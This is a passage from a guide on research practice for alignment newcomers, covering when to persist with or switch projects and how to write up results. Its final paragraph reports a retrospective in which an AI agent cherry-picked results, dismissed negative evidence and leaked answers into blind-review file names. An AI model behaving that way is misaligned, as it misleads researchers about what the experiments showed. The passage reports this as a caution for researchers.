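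The limits can also do harm if people use them as an excuse to leave whenever the work gets difficult. Nanda warns that someone who constantly switches without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. Such people also never practise getting unstuck. He says some researchers need to be told to move on sooner and others to stay longer, and that most people probably know which group they are in.

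Schulman thinks switching too often is the more common mistake. During a long struggle with one idea, a newer one looks better because the researcher hasn't yet seen its problems. But its first results are usually disappointing too, and it will need just as much work. Perez says the fifth or even the twentieth thing on a list may be the first that works, which is a reason to persist with a direction while changing approach often.

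Schulman suggests looking back at how the past several months were spent. He expects many small dead ends, but thinks most of the time should have gone into projects that produced something, such as a paper or a blog post. Too much time on half-finished projects that didn't clearly fail is a sign of switching too often. He also suggests setting aside a fixed amount of time for tempting new ideas, such as one day a week, though he hasn't tried this himself.

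A newcomer following Nanda's guide would fail Schulman's test in her first month, because Nanda has her start with throwaway projects. Schulman originally wrote his advice for new OpenAI fellows and was thinking about problems that take a long time to solve. His test makes sense for a newcomer after three or four months. If she has run eight sprints by then and finished nothing, she should probably stay with the next reasonable project for longer than she wants to.

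Charities face a similar question with much more at stake. In *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good, worried that the community had become too fond of quitting. The Center for Effective Aid Policy's announcement that it was closing had received a lot of praise. The writer had no strong view on whether closing was right, but pointed out that some projects are worth pursuing with only a 20% chance of success, and that these usually look like failures early on.

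A commenter from AIM, an organisation that helps people found charities, replied that people still keep weak projects going for too long. The commenter thought a chance of success isn't enough to justify continuing a project, because the same money and staff could be doing something better. Out of six new charities, the commenter would expect to do more good by closing the weakest two after two years and moving their people and funds to the best two. That is about twice AIM's actual closure rate. The original writer answered that this makes sense for a funder, but that founders who believe in a project might reasonably look for money elsewhere.

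A newcomer is both founder and funder, since her project mainly uses her own time. The 20% argument therefore gives her a reason to continue only if her current project is more likely to succeed than the next idea on her list, or would achieve more if it did. The argument also applies better to work that takes years to show results, such as foreign aid policy. If her experiments take ten minutes and she has seen nothing for two days, slow feedback doesn't explain the lack of results.

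### What a mentor can do

Nanda says that one of the most valuable things he does for his MATS scholars is press them to change direction when their research isn't working. A mentor has watched many projects succeed and fail, so they can also save one that the newcomer was about to abandon, by recognising that the prompt format is wrong or that the effect appears only in larger models.

Supervisors need to hear about problems early enough to help. Perez asks the people he supervises to post an update after each full day of work, covering what they did, what they plan to do next and what is holding them up. He may not reply, but the updates let him step in if he thinks they should work on something else. If they only met weekly, someone who learned nothing on Tuesday and Wednesday might carry on until the following Monday before anyone noticed.

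The newcomer still has to think about a mentor's advice because, as Nanda notes, mentors usually have better general research instincts but know much less about the particular problem than she does. Before a meeting, she can write down whether she expects the mentor to recommend continuing, and why. If the answer surprises her, she should ask about the reasoning, since this is one of the few ways to practise the decision without waiting weeks for the outcome.

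People without a mentor can ask another newcomer or an AI model to fill this role. Because models tend to agree with the user, Nanda suggests telling the model that the work is someone else's and asking for harsh criticism.

### Ending a post-mortem with a decision

Nanda recommends spending at least an hour on a post-mortem after a mini-project and an hour or two after each sprint. The researcher reviews what she tried, what worked, what mistakes she made and what she would do differently. After a sprint, she does this before deciding whether to continue, because a review that follows the decision can easily turn into a defence of it.

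She should start with the log, because people remember the exciting days better than the empty ones. Schulman rereads his notebook every week or two and condenses it into findings, insights, code progress and next steps. Reading several summaries together can also help him notice that he has been jumping between ideas. In a sprint, it helps to mark each entry that changed what she believed. If she marked nine entries in the first four days and none in the last four, that gives her a much clearer picture than a general impression that the sprint went quite well.

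Next, the newcomer works out what failed. "The probe didn't work" might mean that the code had a bug, probing was the wrong approach, the hypothesis was false, or the question was bad. Only a bad question is reason enough by itself to abandon the direction, though the other problems may together justify abandoning it if fixing them would take longer than the question is worth.

Then she compares the project with the best alternative on her list. Nanda suggests judging a new idea by asking how surprised you would be if you worked on it for a month and nothing interesting happened. She can ask this about both projects, using two weeks instead of a month. The time she has already spent shouldn't count in favour of the old project, but the dataset and working code should, because they will make the next two weeks more productive.

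She ends the post-mortem by writing down one of three decisions: continue, keep the direction but change approach, or change direction. She also writes down the main reason and the first experiment she will run next. If she decides to continue, she adds what she expects to have learned by the end of the next sprint. "Keep going and see" doesn't count as a decision, because no result from the next two weeks could show that it was wrong.

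### A borderline case

In an invented example, a newcomer has ten days to find out whether he can tell from a model's activations that it is about to give in to a user. He collects 400 questions that the model answers correctly, and after each answer he tells the model he thinks it is wrong. The model changes its answer 30% of the time. He trains a linear probe to predict whether the model will give in, using the activations just before it replies. The probe is right 71% of the time, but always predicting that the model will keep its answer would be right 70% of the time.

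He tries other layers and a nonlinear probe, with the same result. On the afternoon of day six, he sees that he has learned nothing new since the previous morning. He is well past the five-hour limit. The several approaches he thought he had tried were all versions of one. He will reach the two-day limit the next morning, and he feels like quitting. But he has tried only a few of the possible probes and has no argument that the rest will fail.

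Brando Miranda (2026) advises researchers to find the assumption the whole project depends on and test it with the quickest experiment that would settle it. This project assumes that, before the model writes a word, something inside it already determines whether it will give in. That may be false, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the model may give in on one run and not on another. To check, the newcomer generates the model's reply to his objection ten times for each of 40 of the questions, which takes half an hour.

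The activations before the reply are the same in all ten runs, so no probe can do better than predict the more common outcome for each question. If the model gives in with probability q on a question, the highest possible accuracy on that question is the larger of q and 1 − q. The average of these values over all the questions is the highest accuracy that any probe he tries could reach.

If the model always gave in on 12 of the 40 questions and never on the others, the ceiling would be 100%, so he should look for a bug before giving up on probes. If it gave in about three times out of ten on every question, the ceiling would be 70%, no better than always guessing that it stands firm. Even Steinhardt should accept that as an argument for ruling out the whole approach.

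His result falls in between. The model always gives in on two questions and about a quarter of the time on the rest, so the ceiling is roughly 75%. Even a perfect probe would gain only five points, by recognising one question in 20, so he drops the approach.

The newcomer doesn't abandon the direction yet, because he has just learned that on most questions, whether the model gives in to a user's objection is closer to random than fixed in advance. With four days left, he asks what changes the odds. He predicts that the model will give in at least half the time if the user includes a reason for the objection, and by day eight he has measured a rate of 58%.

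At the post-mortem on day ten, the project looks like a modest success, but most people would have guessed its finding that a model gives in more often when the user offers a reason. All his ideas for the next sprint are more ways to word an objection, and he wouldn't be surprised if two more weeks of this produced nothing interesting. The best alternative on his list is to find out whether refusals of harmful requests also vary when he repeats the same conversation. If they do, a safety test that uses each question only once could be misleading. He can reuse most of his code, so he switches. The decision is close, and a mentor who needed to know how wording affects these models could reasonably have told him to stay for another sprint.

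## What models and data say about persisting or switching

After two days without a result, a researcher can't tell whether her approach is unsound or she hasn't found the right experiment yet. Those two days should lower her confidence more if a sound approach would usually have produced something by then.

Suppose she thinks the approach has a probability p of being sound. A sound approach succeeds at a rate of λ per day, and an unsound one never succeeds. The probability that a sound approach produces nothing in t days is e^(−λt), while for an unsound one it is 1. Bayes' rule then gives

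P(sound, given no success after t days) = p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

With p = 0.4, 40 out of 100 approaches are sound. If these succeed at a rate of 0.5 a day, about 15 of them will have produced nothing after two days, along with all 60 unsound ones. The chance that an approach with no results after two days is sound is therefore 15 in 75, or about 20%. If slower experiments lower the rate to 0.1 a day, about 33 of the 40 will have produced nothing after two days, and the chance is still about 35%. It would take ten days without results to bring it down to 20%.

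Whether to switch depends on how these figures compare with the chance that an untried approach is sound. In the fast case, switching raises her chance of working on something sound from 20% to 40%, which doubles her chance of succeeding in the next hour. In the slow case, it raises the chance only from 35% to 40%, which probably won't make up for the time it would take to build a new dataset.

### Turning the formula into a time limit

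The same assumptions give a best time limit. Suppose each new approach takes s days to set up, and she has plenty of equally promising ones to try. Her average time to a success is shortest if she drops each approach after T days, where

e^(λT) − λT − 1 = λs/(1 − p).

The table uses p = 0.4, a set-up time of half a day and an eight-hour working day.

| Success rate of a sound approach | Chance that it is sound after two fruitless days | Best limit for each approach | Average time to a success |
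|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per day | Almost 0% | 3 hours | 2.3 days |
| 0.5 per day | 20% | 1.6 days | 8.6 days |
| 0.1 per day | 35% | 3.8 days | 32 days |

Short limits suit fast experiments because a few hours without results are already strong evidence against the approach. The three-hour limit in the first row falls between Nanda's two limits for changing approach, and it doesn't depend much on the set-up time. The best limit would be about two and a half hours if set-up took two hours, and about four if it took a full day. But the agreement with Nanda proves little, because the rate of five successes a day is invented. A newcomer whose experiments are as slow as those in the last row needs a month on average to get a result, so no time limit will make the project fit into a sprint.

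A researcher can use her own log to estimate how quickly sound approaches show a first result. Suppose that in her earlier mini-projects, half of the approaches that eventually worked had shown something within three hours. At a constant rate, a quarter of sound approaches would still have shown nothing after six hours. An approach that started with a 40% chance of being sound and had shown nothing by then would be down to 14%. This estimate makes sound approaches look faster than they are, because her log leaves out those that would have worked later if she hadn't given up on them.

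### When the difficulty is unknown

The formula treats λ as known, but a lack of results can also mean that the problem is hard and even a sound approach will take a long time. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) worked out mathematically how a researcher should take this into account.

In Wu's model, a researcher can think up a new approach whenever she likes, but each one requires a fixed amount of resources, such as the effort of getting started on something unfamiliar. Each approach is equally likely to be sound, independently of the others. She divides her time among the approaches she has, aiming to solve the problem as soon as possible. The problem is either easy or hard, which determines how quickly any sound approach succeeds.

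If a researcher knows how hard the problem is, she should work on one approach for a fixed time, then drop it for another and never go back. She learns nothing about the first approach by working on the second, so if the first wasn't worth another hour when she left it, it still isn't. Wu proves that this fixed time is shorter when sound approaches succeed faster, as in the table, and longer when new approaches cost more.

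If a researcher doesn't know how hard the problem is, failures on the second approach should change what she thinks of the first. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per day on an easy problem and 1 per day on a hard one. The researcher should first spend 1.06 days on one approach and the same on a second, then go back and divide about an hour between them before starting a third.

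When she leaves the first approach, the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 60%. It rises to 69% after the second approach also fails. Even a sound approach often produces nothing in a day on a hard problem, so the first failure is now weaker evidence against the first approach, and the chance that the first approach is sound rises from 41% to 43%.

This leaves the first approach's expected success rate at about 0.52 a day, because sound approaches are also slower on a hard problem. But the expected rate for an untried approach falls from 1.05 to 0.98, and starting one takes extra effort. When she first dropped the old approach, continuing with it and starting a new one were equally good, even with that effort counted. Now that a new one is worth less, going back to the old one is better for a while.

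An hour in more than two days is a small correction, too small to support a general argument for persistence, but it is a reason to keep old code and notes easy to return to. She also has a reason to become slightly more patient as failures accumulate, because in the model the best amount of time to spend on each approach before adding another keeps rising.

Real approaches differ more than those in Wu's model, which strengthens the case for going back to an earlier one. A newcomer usually tries her most promising idea first. If the untried ideas look much worse, another day on the first may be the best choice, even if she knows exactly how hard the problem is. Wu also cites a model by Carnehl and Schneider in which someone may return to their first approach because of time pressure alone, since they might not find another in time.

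In Wu's model, the researcher never stops looking for new approaches if hard problems are slow but solvable, even if she wouldn't have started on a problem she knew to be hard. After enough fruitless work on the same few approaches, she becomes convinced that all of them were unsound. She learns nothing about the problem's difficulty from working on an unsound approach, so her estimate of it moves back towards its initial value, and a new approach looks worthwhile again. If hard problems are impossible, she should try only up to a maximum number of approaches.

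The model contains only one problem, so it doesn't show when to abandon a direction for another question.

### Why Wu's entrepreneur tries too few approaches

Wu also considers an entrepreneur who works on a problem with an investor's support. The investor can't see how the entrepreneur divides the work. Both want to succeed as early as possible, but the entrepreneur receives only a share of the reward and bears the whole cost of coming up with new approaches.

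Suppose a new approach would add 10 to the project's expected value and require effort worth 4. Someone who kept the whole reward would start it, but an entrepreneur with a 30% share would put in 4 to gain 3. So the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries fewer than would be best for the entrepreneur and investor together. A larger share would help, but the investor would then keep less of any success.

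A newcomer and a mentor are in a slightly similar position if the mentor benefits from a good paper and the newcomer has to do the tedious work of starting again. This might be one reason mentors so often press people to switch. The comparison is loose, because a newcomer usually gets much of the credit and a mentor can ask to see the log. Unlike Wu's investor, a mentor can also make starting again easier by handing over working code or a dataset.

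### What happened to 16,091 internet proposals

Wu's results are purely theoretical. Data on when people quit are scarce because most records of research contain only papers and patents, which come from projects that worked. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) uses an exception: the archives of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary organisation that develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a proposal. Other engineers criticise it by email and at meetings, and its authors revise it until the organisation reaches a rough consensus to publish it or the authors give up. The archives contain every version, including those of abandoned proposals.

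The dataset covers 16,091 proposals first submitted between 1996 and 2009, of which 24% were published. Authors dropped almost 40% without revising them once, but fewer than 10% of the proposals that reached a fifth version ended there.

Nobody can observe how many of the abandoned proposals were good, so Ganglmair and colleagues estimated this from the timing of the decisions. They assumed that a proposal has a probability p of being good, meaning able to win a consensus, and that each revision of a good proposal has a probability b of achieving the breakthrough. In the model, a proposal's authors weigh the cost of each revision against the expected gain before making it. The economists measured the value of a published standard by how often patents cited it. They then searched for the values of p, b and the costs that best fitted the record of 14,444 proposals for new standards.

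Their main estimates are p = 0.59 and b = 0.17. The authors' beliefs follow the same formula as above, except that t counts revisions instead of days, so (1 − b)^t replaces e^(−λt). A proposal still has a 36% chance of being good after five revisions without a breakthrough, and an 18% chance after ten.

Because people learn so slowly, they abandon many good ideas. The estimates imply that only 31% of good proposals are published. The model assumes that authors make the best decision they can with what they know, so this figure doesn't mean that they quit too early. Most standards bring a modest reward, and authors have other things to do, so it can be sensible to give up on a proposal that might well be good. A newcomer who drops directions after a sprint should expect to lose some good ones too.

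The exact figures depend on assumptions, for example that a revision costs the same before and after the breakthrough. In other versions of the analysis, b ranges from 0.10 to 0.35 and p from 0.32 to 0.75. The online appendix to the journal version (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2024) keeps the main estimate of b at 0.17, and further checks give values between 0.10 and 0.29.

### Newcomers learn more slowly

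The economists also let the speed of learning, b, vary with a team's experience. They estimated b at 0.24 for teams in which nobody had submitted a proposal before and 0.35 for the most experienced teams. Both figures are higher than the main estimate because this part of the analysis estimates costs differently. After three revisions without a breakthrough, a first-time team's proposal would have a 26% chance of being good, compared with 18% for an experienced team's.

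This complicates the usual argument that newcomers should give up sooner because their ideas are worse. If a sound approach succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a day in the calculation behind the table, lowering the chance that each approach is sound from 40% to 20% shortens the best time limit from 1.6 days to 1.4. But if the newcomer also takes twice as long to get a sound approach to work, the best limit rises to two days. Poor ideas alone are also a weak reason to switch if the next idea is just as likely to be poor.

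Learning was faster on proposals that got more attention from other people. The quarter of proposals with the fewest emails per revision had a b of 0.15, and the quarter with the most had 0.34. Good comments may have helped authors find out sooner whether they could win a consensus, although promising proposals may also have attracted more email. The number of authors made almost no difference.

A simulation by Ganglmair and colleagues supports short limits more directly. They kept the true share of good proposals at 59% and varied what the simulated teams believed it to be. Pessimistic teams missed some good ideas but still captured much of the available value. Overconfident teams did much worse because they kept revising hopeless proposals. If beginners are as easily convinced of their own ideas as Nanda thinks, a slightly short limit will probably harm them less than a much too long one.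 However, the simulation treats time spent on a bad proposal as entirely wasted, while a newcomer may learn a useful technique from a failed project.

In these proposals, as in a two-week alignment project, authors have to keep deciding whether to continue when they don't know if their idea is good. Otherwise the two are quite different. Proposal authors revised about once every three months, and even the average team had a member with 15 earlier submissions. The breakthrough was agreement among engineers, some of whom had commercial interests in the outcome, whereas a newcomer studying a model is trying to find out whether something is true.

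Ganglmair and colleagues also note that authors in their model learn from good news. A breakthrough shows them that a proposal is good, and until one arrives they gradually become more doubtful. The paper contrasts this with late-stage drug development, where companies learn mainly from bad news, such as a trial showing that a drug isn't safe. An alignment researcher can often get bad news early, for example with a half-hour check like the one that showed a newcomer how little even a perfect probe could gain. A time limit is most useful when no such check is available.

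### Teaching founders to test their ideas

The internet data show when people quit, but not whether teaching them to test their ideas would change their decisions. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomised trials of such teaching with 759 firms, most of them early-stage start-ups. The first trial ran in Milan in 2016, and the others ran in Milan, Turin and London between 2017 and 2019.

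The researchers taught one group of founders to behave like scientists by setting out a theory of why their business should work, deriving hypotheses from it, testing them rigorously and using the results to decide whether to continue, change the plan or stop. In the first trial, the comparison group also received ten sessions of business training, including how to get feedback from the market, but its members followed their own intuitions about how to judge their ideas.

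Founders who learned the scientific approach were more likely to abandon their ideas. The effect appeared in all three new trials, but the first trial, with only 116 firms, was too small to show it consistently. The researchers count this as a benefit because it frees people to do something more valuable. They suggest the training made founders think harder about what could go wrong, and therefore demand better evidence before considering an idea worth pursuing.

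The results for pivots are less settled. Camuffo and colleagues call a pivot radical if the firm changes what it offers or whom it serves. The first trial found that trained founders made radical pivots more often. An earlier version of the larger study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported fewer pivots among trained founders. The published version concludes that training made founders more likely to pivot once or twice, and less likely to pivot more than twice or not at all.

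These findings can all be true, because discouraging both extremes can raise or lower the total number of pivots, depending on how many firms would have been at each extreme. The pattern is also plausible, since someone who tests an idea properly should notice when it is wrong and then have a better reason for choosing the next one. But the interpretation changed between versions of the study, even though the 759 firms were the same, so the evidence for an effect on pivots is weaker than the evidence for an effect on abandoning ideas.

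Firms that pivoted once or twice also tended to perform better. The researchers randomly assigned the training, not the number of pivots, so this doesn't show that pivoting once or twice improves a business. Some founders may have pivoted because they had better ideas to move on to, and done well because of those ideas.

Start-up founders, like alignment newcomers, often begin with an untested idea of their own and are reluctant to give it up. Of the evidence on quitting, the trials come closest to testing advice like Nanda's, because founders were randomly assigned to receive the training. But a start-up takes months to find out whether customers want something, and the first trial followed its firms for about a year. The founders also learned to test hypotheses rather than to obey time limits. Alignment newcomers are already supposed to behave like scientists, so the same training might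 have less effect on them.

A stronger test would give a two-day limit to a randomly chosen half of a group of newcomers, then ask experts who didn't know which people had the limit to judge what everyone had learned after three months. A programme with 100 participants could run this test cheaply, though it would probably detect only a large difference.

### Exploring first and then staying

Over a whole career, the best-known work tends to come from people who try many things and then stop switching. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied hot streaks, periods in which someone produces a cluster of unusually successful works, among 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They measured success by auction prices for art, viewers' ratings for films, and citations in the first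 ten years for scientific papers.

They used software to sort each person's works into styles or topics, then measured how evenly the person divided their output among them. The measure is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n,

where pᵢ is the share of works on topic i and n is the number of works. Someone who writes six papers on six different topics scores 1, and someone who writes all six on the same topic scores 0. For example, the chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak, when he was working on many different subjects. During the streak he scored 0.25, because he concentrated on a way of turning large molecules into charged particles, for which he later won a Nobel Prize.

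To find out whether this was typical, the team compared real careers with versions in which a hot streak started at a random time. In all three professions, people's work was more varied than expected before a streak and more focused than expected during it. When people moved from exploration to focus, the chance that a hot streak began was 19.2% above the baseline for scientists, 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. The chance was below the baseline for exploration without later focus and for focus without earlier exploration.

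The pattern held when the team accounted for career stage and how successful a person's work usually was. Even people who normally stuck to one subject became more exploratory before a hot streak. But the study can't show that exploring and then focusing causes success. Someone who has just had a big success has an obvious reason to do more of the same, and others may offer them money to do it.

Liu and colleagues also studied a much longer timescale. They measured scientists' shifts between topics over two-year periods, so their results are almost no help in deciding whether to spend four or six days of a sprint exploring. The results are more relevant to how a newcomer chooses one project after another. Several mini-projects on different questions would count as exploration, and a series of sprints on the best of those questions would count as focus. Someone who was still changing direction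 every two weeks after a year would only have explored, which was associated in this study with a lower chance of a hot streak.

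## Writing up what was found

By the end of a good sprint, a researcher may have 200 log entries and a firm belief that something is true. Distillation means turning these into a few claims and supporting them with the stronger evidence needed to convince a sceptical reader who hasn't seen the work.

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025) therefore recommends checking the evidence again before writing. Ideally, researchers would verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least three-quarters of them, and redo the most important ones by a different method. Nanda also thinks the 5% significance threshold is too lenient. He cites 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less held up, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. He is sceptical of exploratory results unless their p-values are below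 0.001. The psychology figures may not carry over to language models, but a newcomer can often follow this advice with little effort by running 200 more prompts.

### From claims to full text

In Nanda's method, the researcher compresses the project as far as possible and then expands it in steps. She starts with one to three claims, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. To find these claims, she can describe the project to someone and ask what they found most interesting, or ask them to repeat it back.

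The wording of a claim determines how much evidence it needs. "We found a case where this happens" needs one trustworthy example, while "this is common" needs examples from many contexts. If the evidence falls short, the researcher can narrow the claim or call the evidence tentative. A theory can also make correct predictions and still be wrong. Nanda once correctly predicted several results from his theory of how a small network did its calculations, but later work found that a different explanation was right.

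In *How to win a best paper award*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2026) is stricter. He allows exactly one idea per paper, though several experiments can support it, because he thinks readers offered several ideas will remember none. Nanda wants multiple claims to share a theme, so the two differ little in practice. A sprint seldom produces enough evidence for more than one or two claims anyway.

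Under each claim, the researcher lists the one to three experiments that best support it, preferably of different kinds. She then asks whether the claim could be false even if the evidence is true.

The next step is to write an abstract for people who will read nothing else. Carlini's abstracts usually have five sentences, which give the topic, the problem, the method, the result and why it matters. His favourite abstracts all contain at least one specific number. He advises against hedging in the abstract, whereas Nanda suggests ending it with how strong the evidence is, for example by calling the work a preliminary step. Nanda's advice is safer for a newcomer, since many readers will never reach the limitations section.

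She then expands the summary into a bullet outline, first of the introduction and then of the whole piece, and cuts any bullet the piece doesn't need. Feedback is most useful at this point, because Nanda finds it much faster to comment on an outline than on eight pages of dense prose, and the researcher can still change a claim without rewriting everything. People without a mentor can swap drafts with another newcomer. It also helps to ask someone who hasn't followed the project, because the researcher can no longer tell which ideas will be unfamiliar to readers. Carlini writes for the person he was six months earlier.

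The introduction explains the question, what other people already knew and what is new. For the Othello project, Nanda had to make clear that Li's team had already found the board inside the network and that his own contribution was finding it with a linear probe.

The researcher should make rough figures before writing the full text, since a plot may show that the evidence is weaker than she remembered. Carlini wants each figure to make sense without the rest of the paper. If a figure's message doesn't fit in one sentence, he considers the figure too complicated.

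The full text describes the experiments in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, states their limitations and includes some randomly chosen examples. Less important results can go in an appendix. Nanda also likes to see an appendix or blog post on what was difficult, what went wrong and what the researcher suspects but can't defend. Papers usually leave this out, though it could save the next person days.

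### Two claims from a page of notes

Suppose the newcomer studying the end-of-turn marker has finished a ten-day sprint. Below are her notes, with results made up for this example, and what she does with each note.

| Note | Use in the write-up |
|---|---|
| Day 3: swapped markers between requests about cats and tax; answers kept their topics | One sentence of background |
| Day 4: swapped markers between three harmful and three harmless requests; model refused the harmless ones | Explains where the idea came from |
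| Day 5: tried 12 layers on ten pairs of requests; layer 14 had the largest effect | Method |
| Day 6: predicted that swapping would at least halve the long answers | Evidence for claim 1 |
| Day 6: swapped markers in 50 new pairs of one-sentence and full-page requests; median long answer fell from 410 words to 95 | Evidence for claim 1 |
| Day 7: gave 40 new harmless requests the markers from harmful ones; refusals rose from 1 to 31 | Evidence for claim 2 |
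| Day 7: swapped markers between 50 pairs of one-sentence requests on different topics; lengths barely changed and there were no refusals | Control for both claims |
| Day 8: probe on the marker predicted answer length fairly well | Appendix |
| Day 8: two of the day 6 answers switched to French; no idea why | Appendix |
| Day 9: tried steering with the average difference between markers; got garbled text | Appendix |

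Her first attempt at a claim is "The end-of-turn marker stores the kind of reply a request calls for." All her results could be true and this could still be false. She tested only length and refusal, and the model might store the same information elsewhere too. She replaces it with two narrower claims:

1. In this model, activations at the end-of-turn marker affect the length of the answer. Swapping them between requests for one sentence and requests for a full page cut the median long answer from 410 words to 95. Swapping them between one-sentence requests on different topics had almost no effect.
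2. These activations also affect whether the model refuses. When they came from a harmful request, the model refused 31 of 40 harmless requests, compared with 1 of 40 normally. The control swaps caused no refusals.

She adds that every request in the length test said how long the answer should be, so the first claim may not apply when the user doesn't specify a length.

Her new claims are less exciting, but in each she reports what she did and what happened. She explains that she used earlier requests to choose the layer and form her idea about refusals, then tested both on new requests. She puts the French answers in the appendix because leaving out a strange result would make the experiment look cleaner than it was.

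### Missing experiments

The newcomer could probably remove her limitation in an afternoon. She needs questions that don't mention length, some with short answers, such as "What is the capital of Peru?", and others that need several paragraphs. If swapping the markers still shortens the long answers, she can broaden the first claim. If it doesn't, the marker may carry only explicit instructions about length, and she would have to go back to testing or to exploring how the model chooses a length when nobody specifies one.

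She hadn't noticed this gap in her log because "50 pairs, long answers got short" was enough to remind her what she had done. To explain the experiment to a stranger, she had to describe the requests, and then the problem was obvious. According to *How I Think About My Research Process*, people commonly say that they didn't really understand their project until they wrote it up.

Carlini tries to run the experiment that would answer a sceptical reader's question before the reader asks it. He has at times spent several hours on work that let him change "sometimes" to "usually". But he also warns against running every experiment related to an idea. The newcomer should run the test that takes an afternoon, because it could change her first claim. She doesn't need to repeat everything on four more models, which might take a week, because she has already limited her claims to one model.

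Carlini starts even earlier, and often writes the conclusion before doing the research, assuming every experiment goes as he hopes. If all he can do in it is repeat the results, he drops the project. This is a good test of whether a question matters, but a beginner might then look for results that fit the conclusion. She could guard against this by also writing what she would conclude if the main experiment failed.

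### Writing for reviewers

Although it is useful to think about the write-up early, doing so with reviewers in mind can distort a project. *How I Think About My Research Process* warns that people who aim for a conference from the start may choose questions that look good over ones that matter, and evidence that reviewers will like. For example, the newcomer might leave out 20 randomly chosen answers that show her effect clearly and add a barely related table of benchmark scores. Nanda would keep the answers, because he thinks researchers should ask whether evidence ought to change a reader's mind, even if it isn't what a rigorous paper typically contains.

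*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* says that reviewers often favour work that is exciting or doesn't challenge their beliefs. Nanda supports this with an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference, in which two separate sets of reviewers judged some of the same papers. He considers the results poor. Such an experiment can show that decisions are inconsistent, but not what kind of work reviewers prefer. Carlini's impression is that boring papers are accepted more easily than interesting ones.

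Nanda also believes that complicated language hurts a paper's chances. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports on a study by De Vaan and colleagues, which found that before large language models (LLMs), papers with the most complex language were the most likely to be published. That relationship has since disappeared. The earlier pattern doesn't prove that complex language helped, since better research may have been harder to describe. But a newcomer now has even less reason to make her writing sound impressive.

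Nanda acknowledges that a conference paper can still help a beginner's career. He advises the people he mentors to do the best science they can for most of the project and to make the paper appealing to reviewers only near the end, when reviewers' tastes can affect the presentation but not the choice of question. If those changes make the paper worse, the mentees can undo them before posting it online.

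### What to write for each kind of project

A mini-project usually needs only a post-mortem. The reader is the researcher herself, so she can skip the background and polished figures.

An application task needs a summary and a report. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda allows extra time for the summary and says his ideal application teaches him something new by identifying a hypothesis, gathering evidence for and against it, and explaining the results clearly. Older guidance for his programme, in MATS's *AI Interpretability*, says a small, rigorous claim is much better than a fascinating but overconfident one. An applicant whose hypothesis turned out to be false can therefore still submit good work.

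A successful sprint is worth writing up publicly, which also gives potential mentors and employers something to judge. Nanda doesn't think it matters much whether the write-up is a blog post or a paper. A post is easier to write, and the newcomer's two claims would fit in one. If a project works but won't make a good paper, Carlini suggests turning it into a blog post or a workshop paper (workshops are smaller events, often attached to conferences) and moving on.

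### Are negative results worth publishing?

Nanda considers it very valuable to show that a promising hypothesis is false, or that a popular paper's result doesn't hold up when someone carefully repeats the experiment. He admits that many reviewers seem to disagree. Steinhardt, who thinks one failed attempt is weak evidence about an approach, is much less keen on publishing negative results unless they explain the failure.

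They disagree less than this suggests, because Nanda wants negative results to be well analysed and also worries about failures that show only that the researcher made a mistake. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being sound, and an expert would get a sound method to work 90% of the time and a beginner 40% of the time. The chance that the method is sound falls to 9% if the expert fails, but only to 38% if the beginner does. A beginner can make her failure more informative by showing that the same code reproduces a known result.

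Their views also fit different kinds of claim. Steinhardt's objection applies to broad conclusions such as "probes can't detect whether a model will give in to a user", which nobody can establish by trying three probes. The objection is much weaker against a failed replication of a published experiment, because the original paper specified the method. Even if nobody knows why the replication failed, readers have a reason to trust the original result less. Nanda would probably see more value in such a result than Steinhardt would.

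The newcomer who tried to predict when a model would give in has a negative result that should be worth writing up. His probes failed, and he showed that even a perfect probe could have done only slightly better. Reporting the failure alone would be of little use, but the second finding explains it and could save someone else from building a better probe for the same task. A few paragraphs and one plot would be enough.

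### Using language models to draft and criticise

A researcher with writer's block can give a language model her outline and ask for a first draft. Nanda recommends this partly because frustration with a bad draft can get people writing, but he says not to copy the draft into the paper. When he used Gemini 2.5 Pro for *How I Think About My Research Process*, he gave it a long voice memo and a large collection of his earlier posts.

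*Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything* opposes using AI to write text, though it accepts AI feedback and AI edits that a person deliberately approves. One reason is that AI prose can be vague or wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Another is that writing is part of thinking. Better models weaken the first reason but not the second. If the newcomer had asked a model to turn her log into prose, she might never have described her requests herself and noticed what was wrong with them.

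AI prose can also lose readers. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, Mills (2026) says he stops reading much faster when he notices AI prose than when he sees typos. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), a reply written with Claude, defends some forms of LLM-assisted writing. According to Stafiniak, Mills objects that a model can turn a muddled idea into clear paragraphs. That is a good reason for a newcomer to write the claims, evidence and limitations herself before asking a model for anything.

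Using a model as a critic carries less risk because she can ignore bad suggestions. She could paste in her two claims and the evidence for them, say that someone else wrote them, and ask how the claims could be false even if the evidence is true. She could also ask a model that hasn't seen the project to explain it back to her, which would reveal some of the places where she assumed readers knew too much.

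If an AI agent ran the experiments, the researcher needs to check them before writing anything. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, written by someone who attended the programme in early 2026, reports that Claude (Opus 4.6 and 4.7) cherry-picked results and dismissed negative evidence as noise. When asked to set up a blind review of some data, it often put the answer in the file name. Newer models may do better, but the researcher is still responsible for what she publishes. She should at least read some of the raw data and recalculate every number in her claims.

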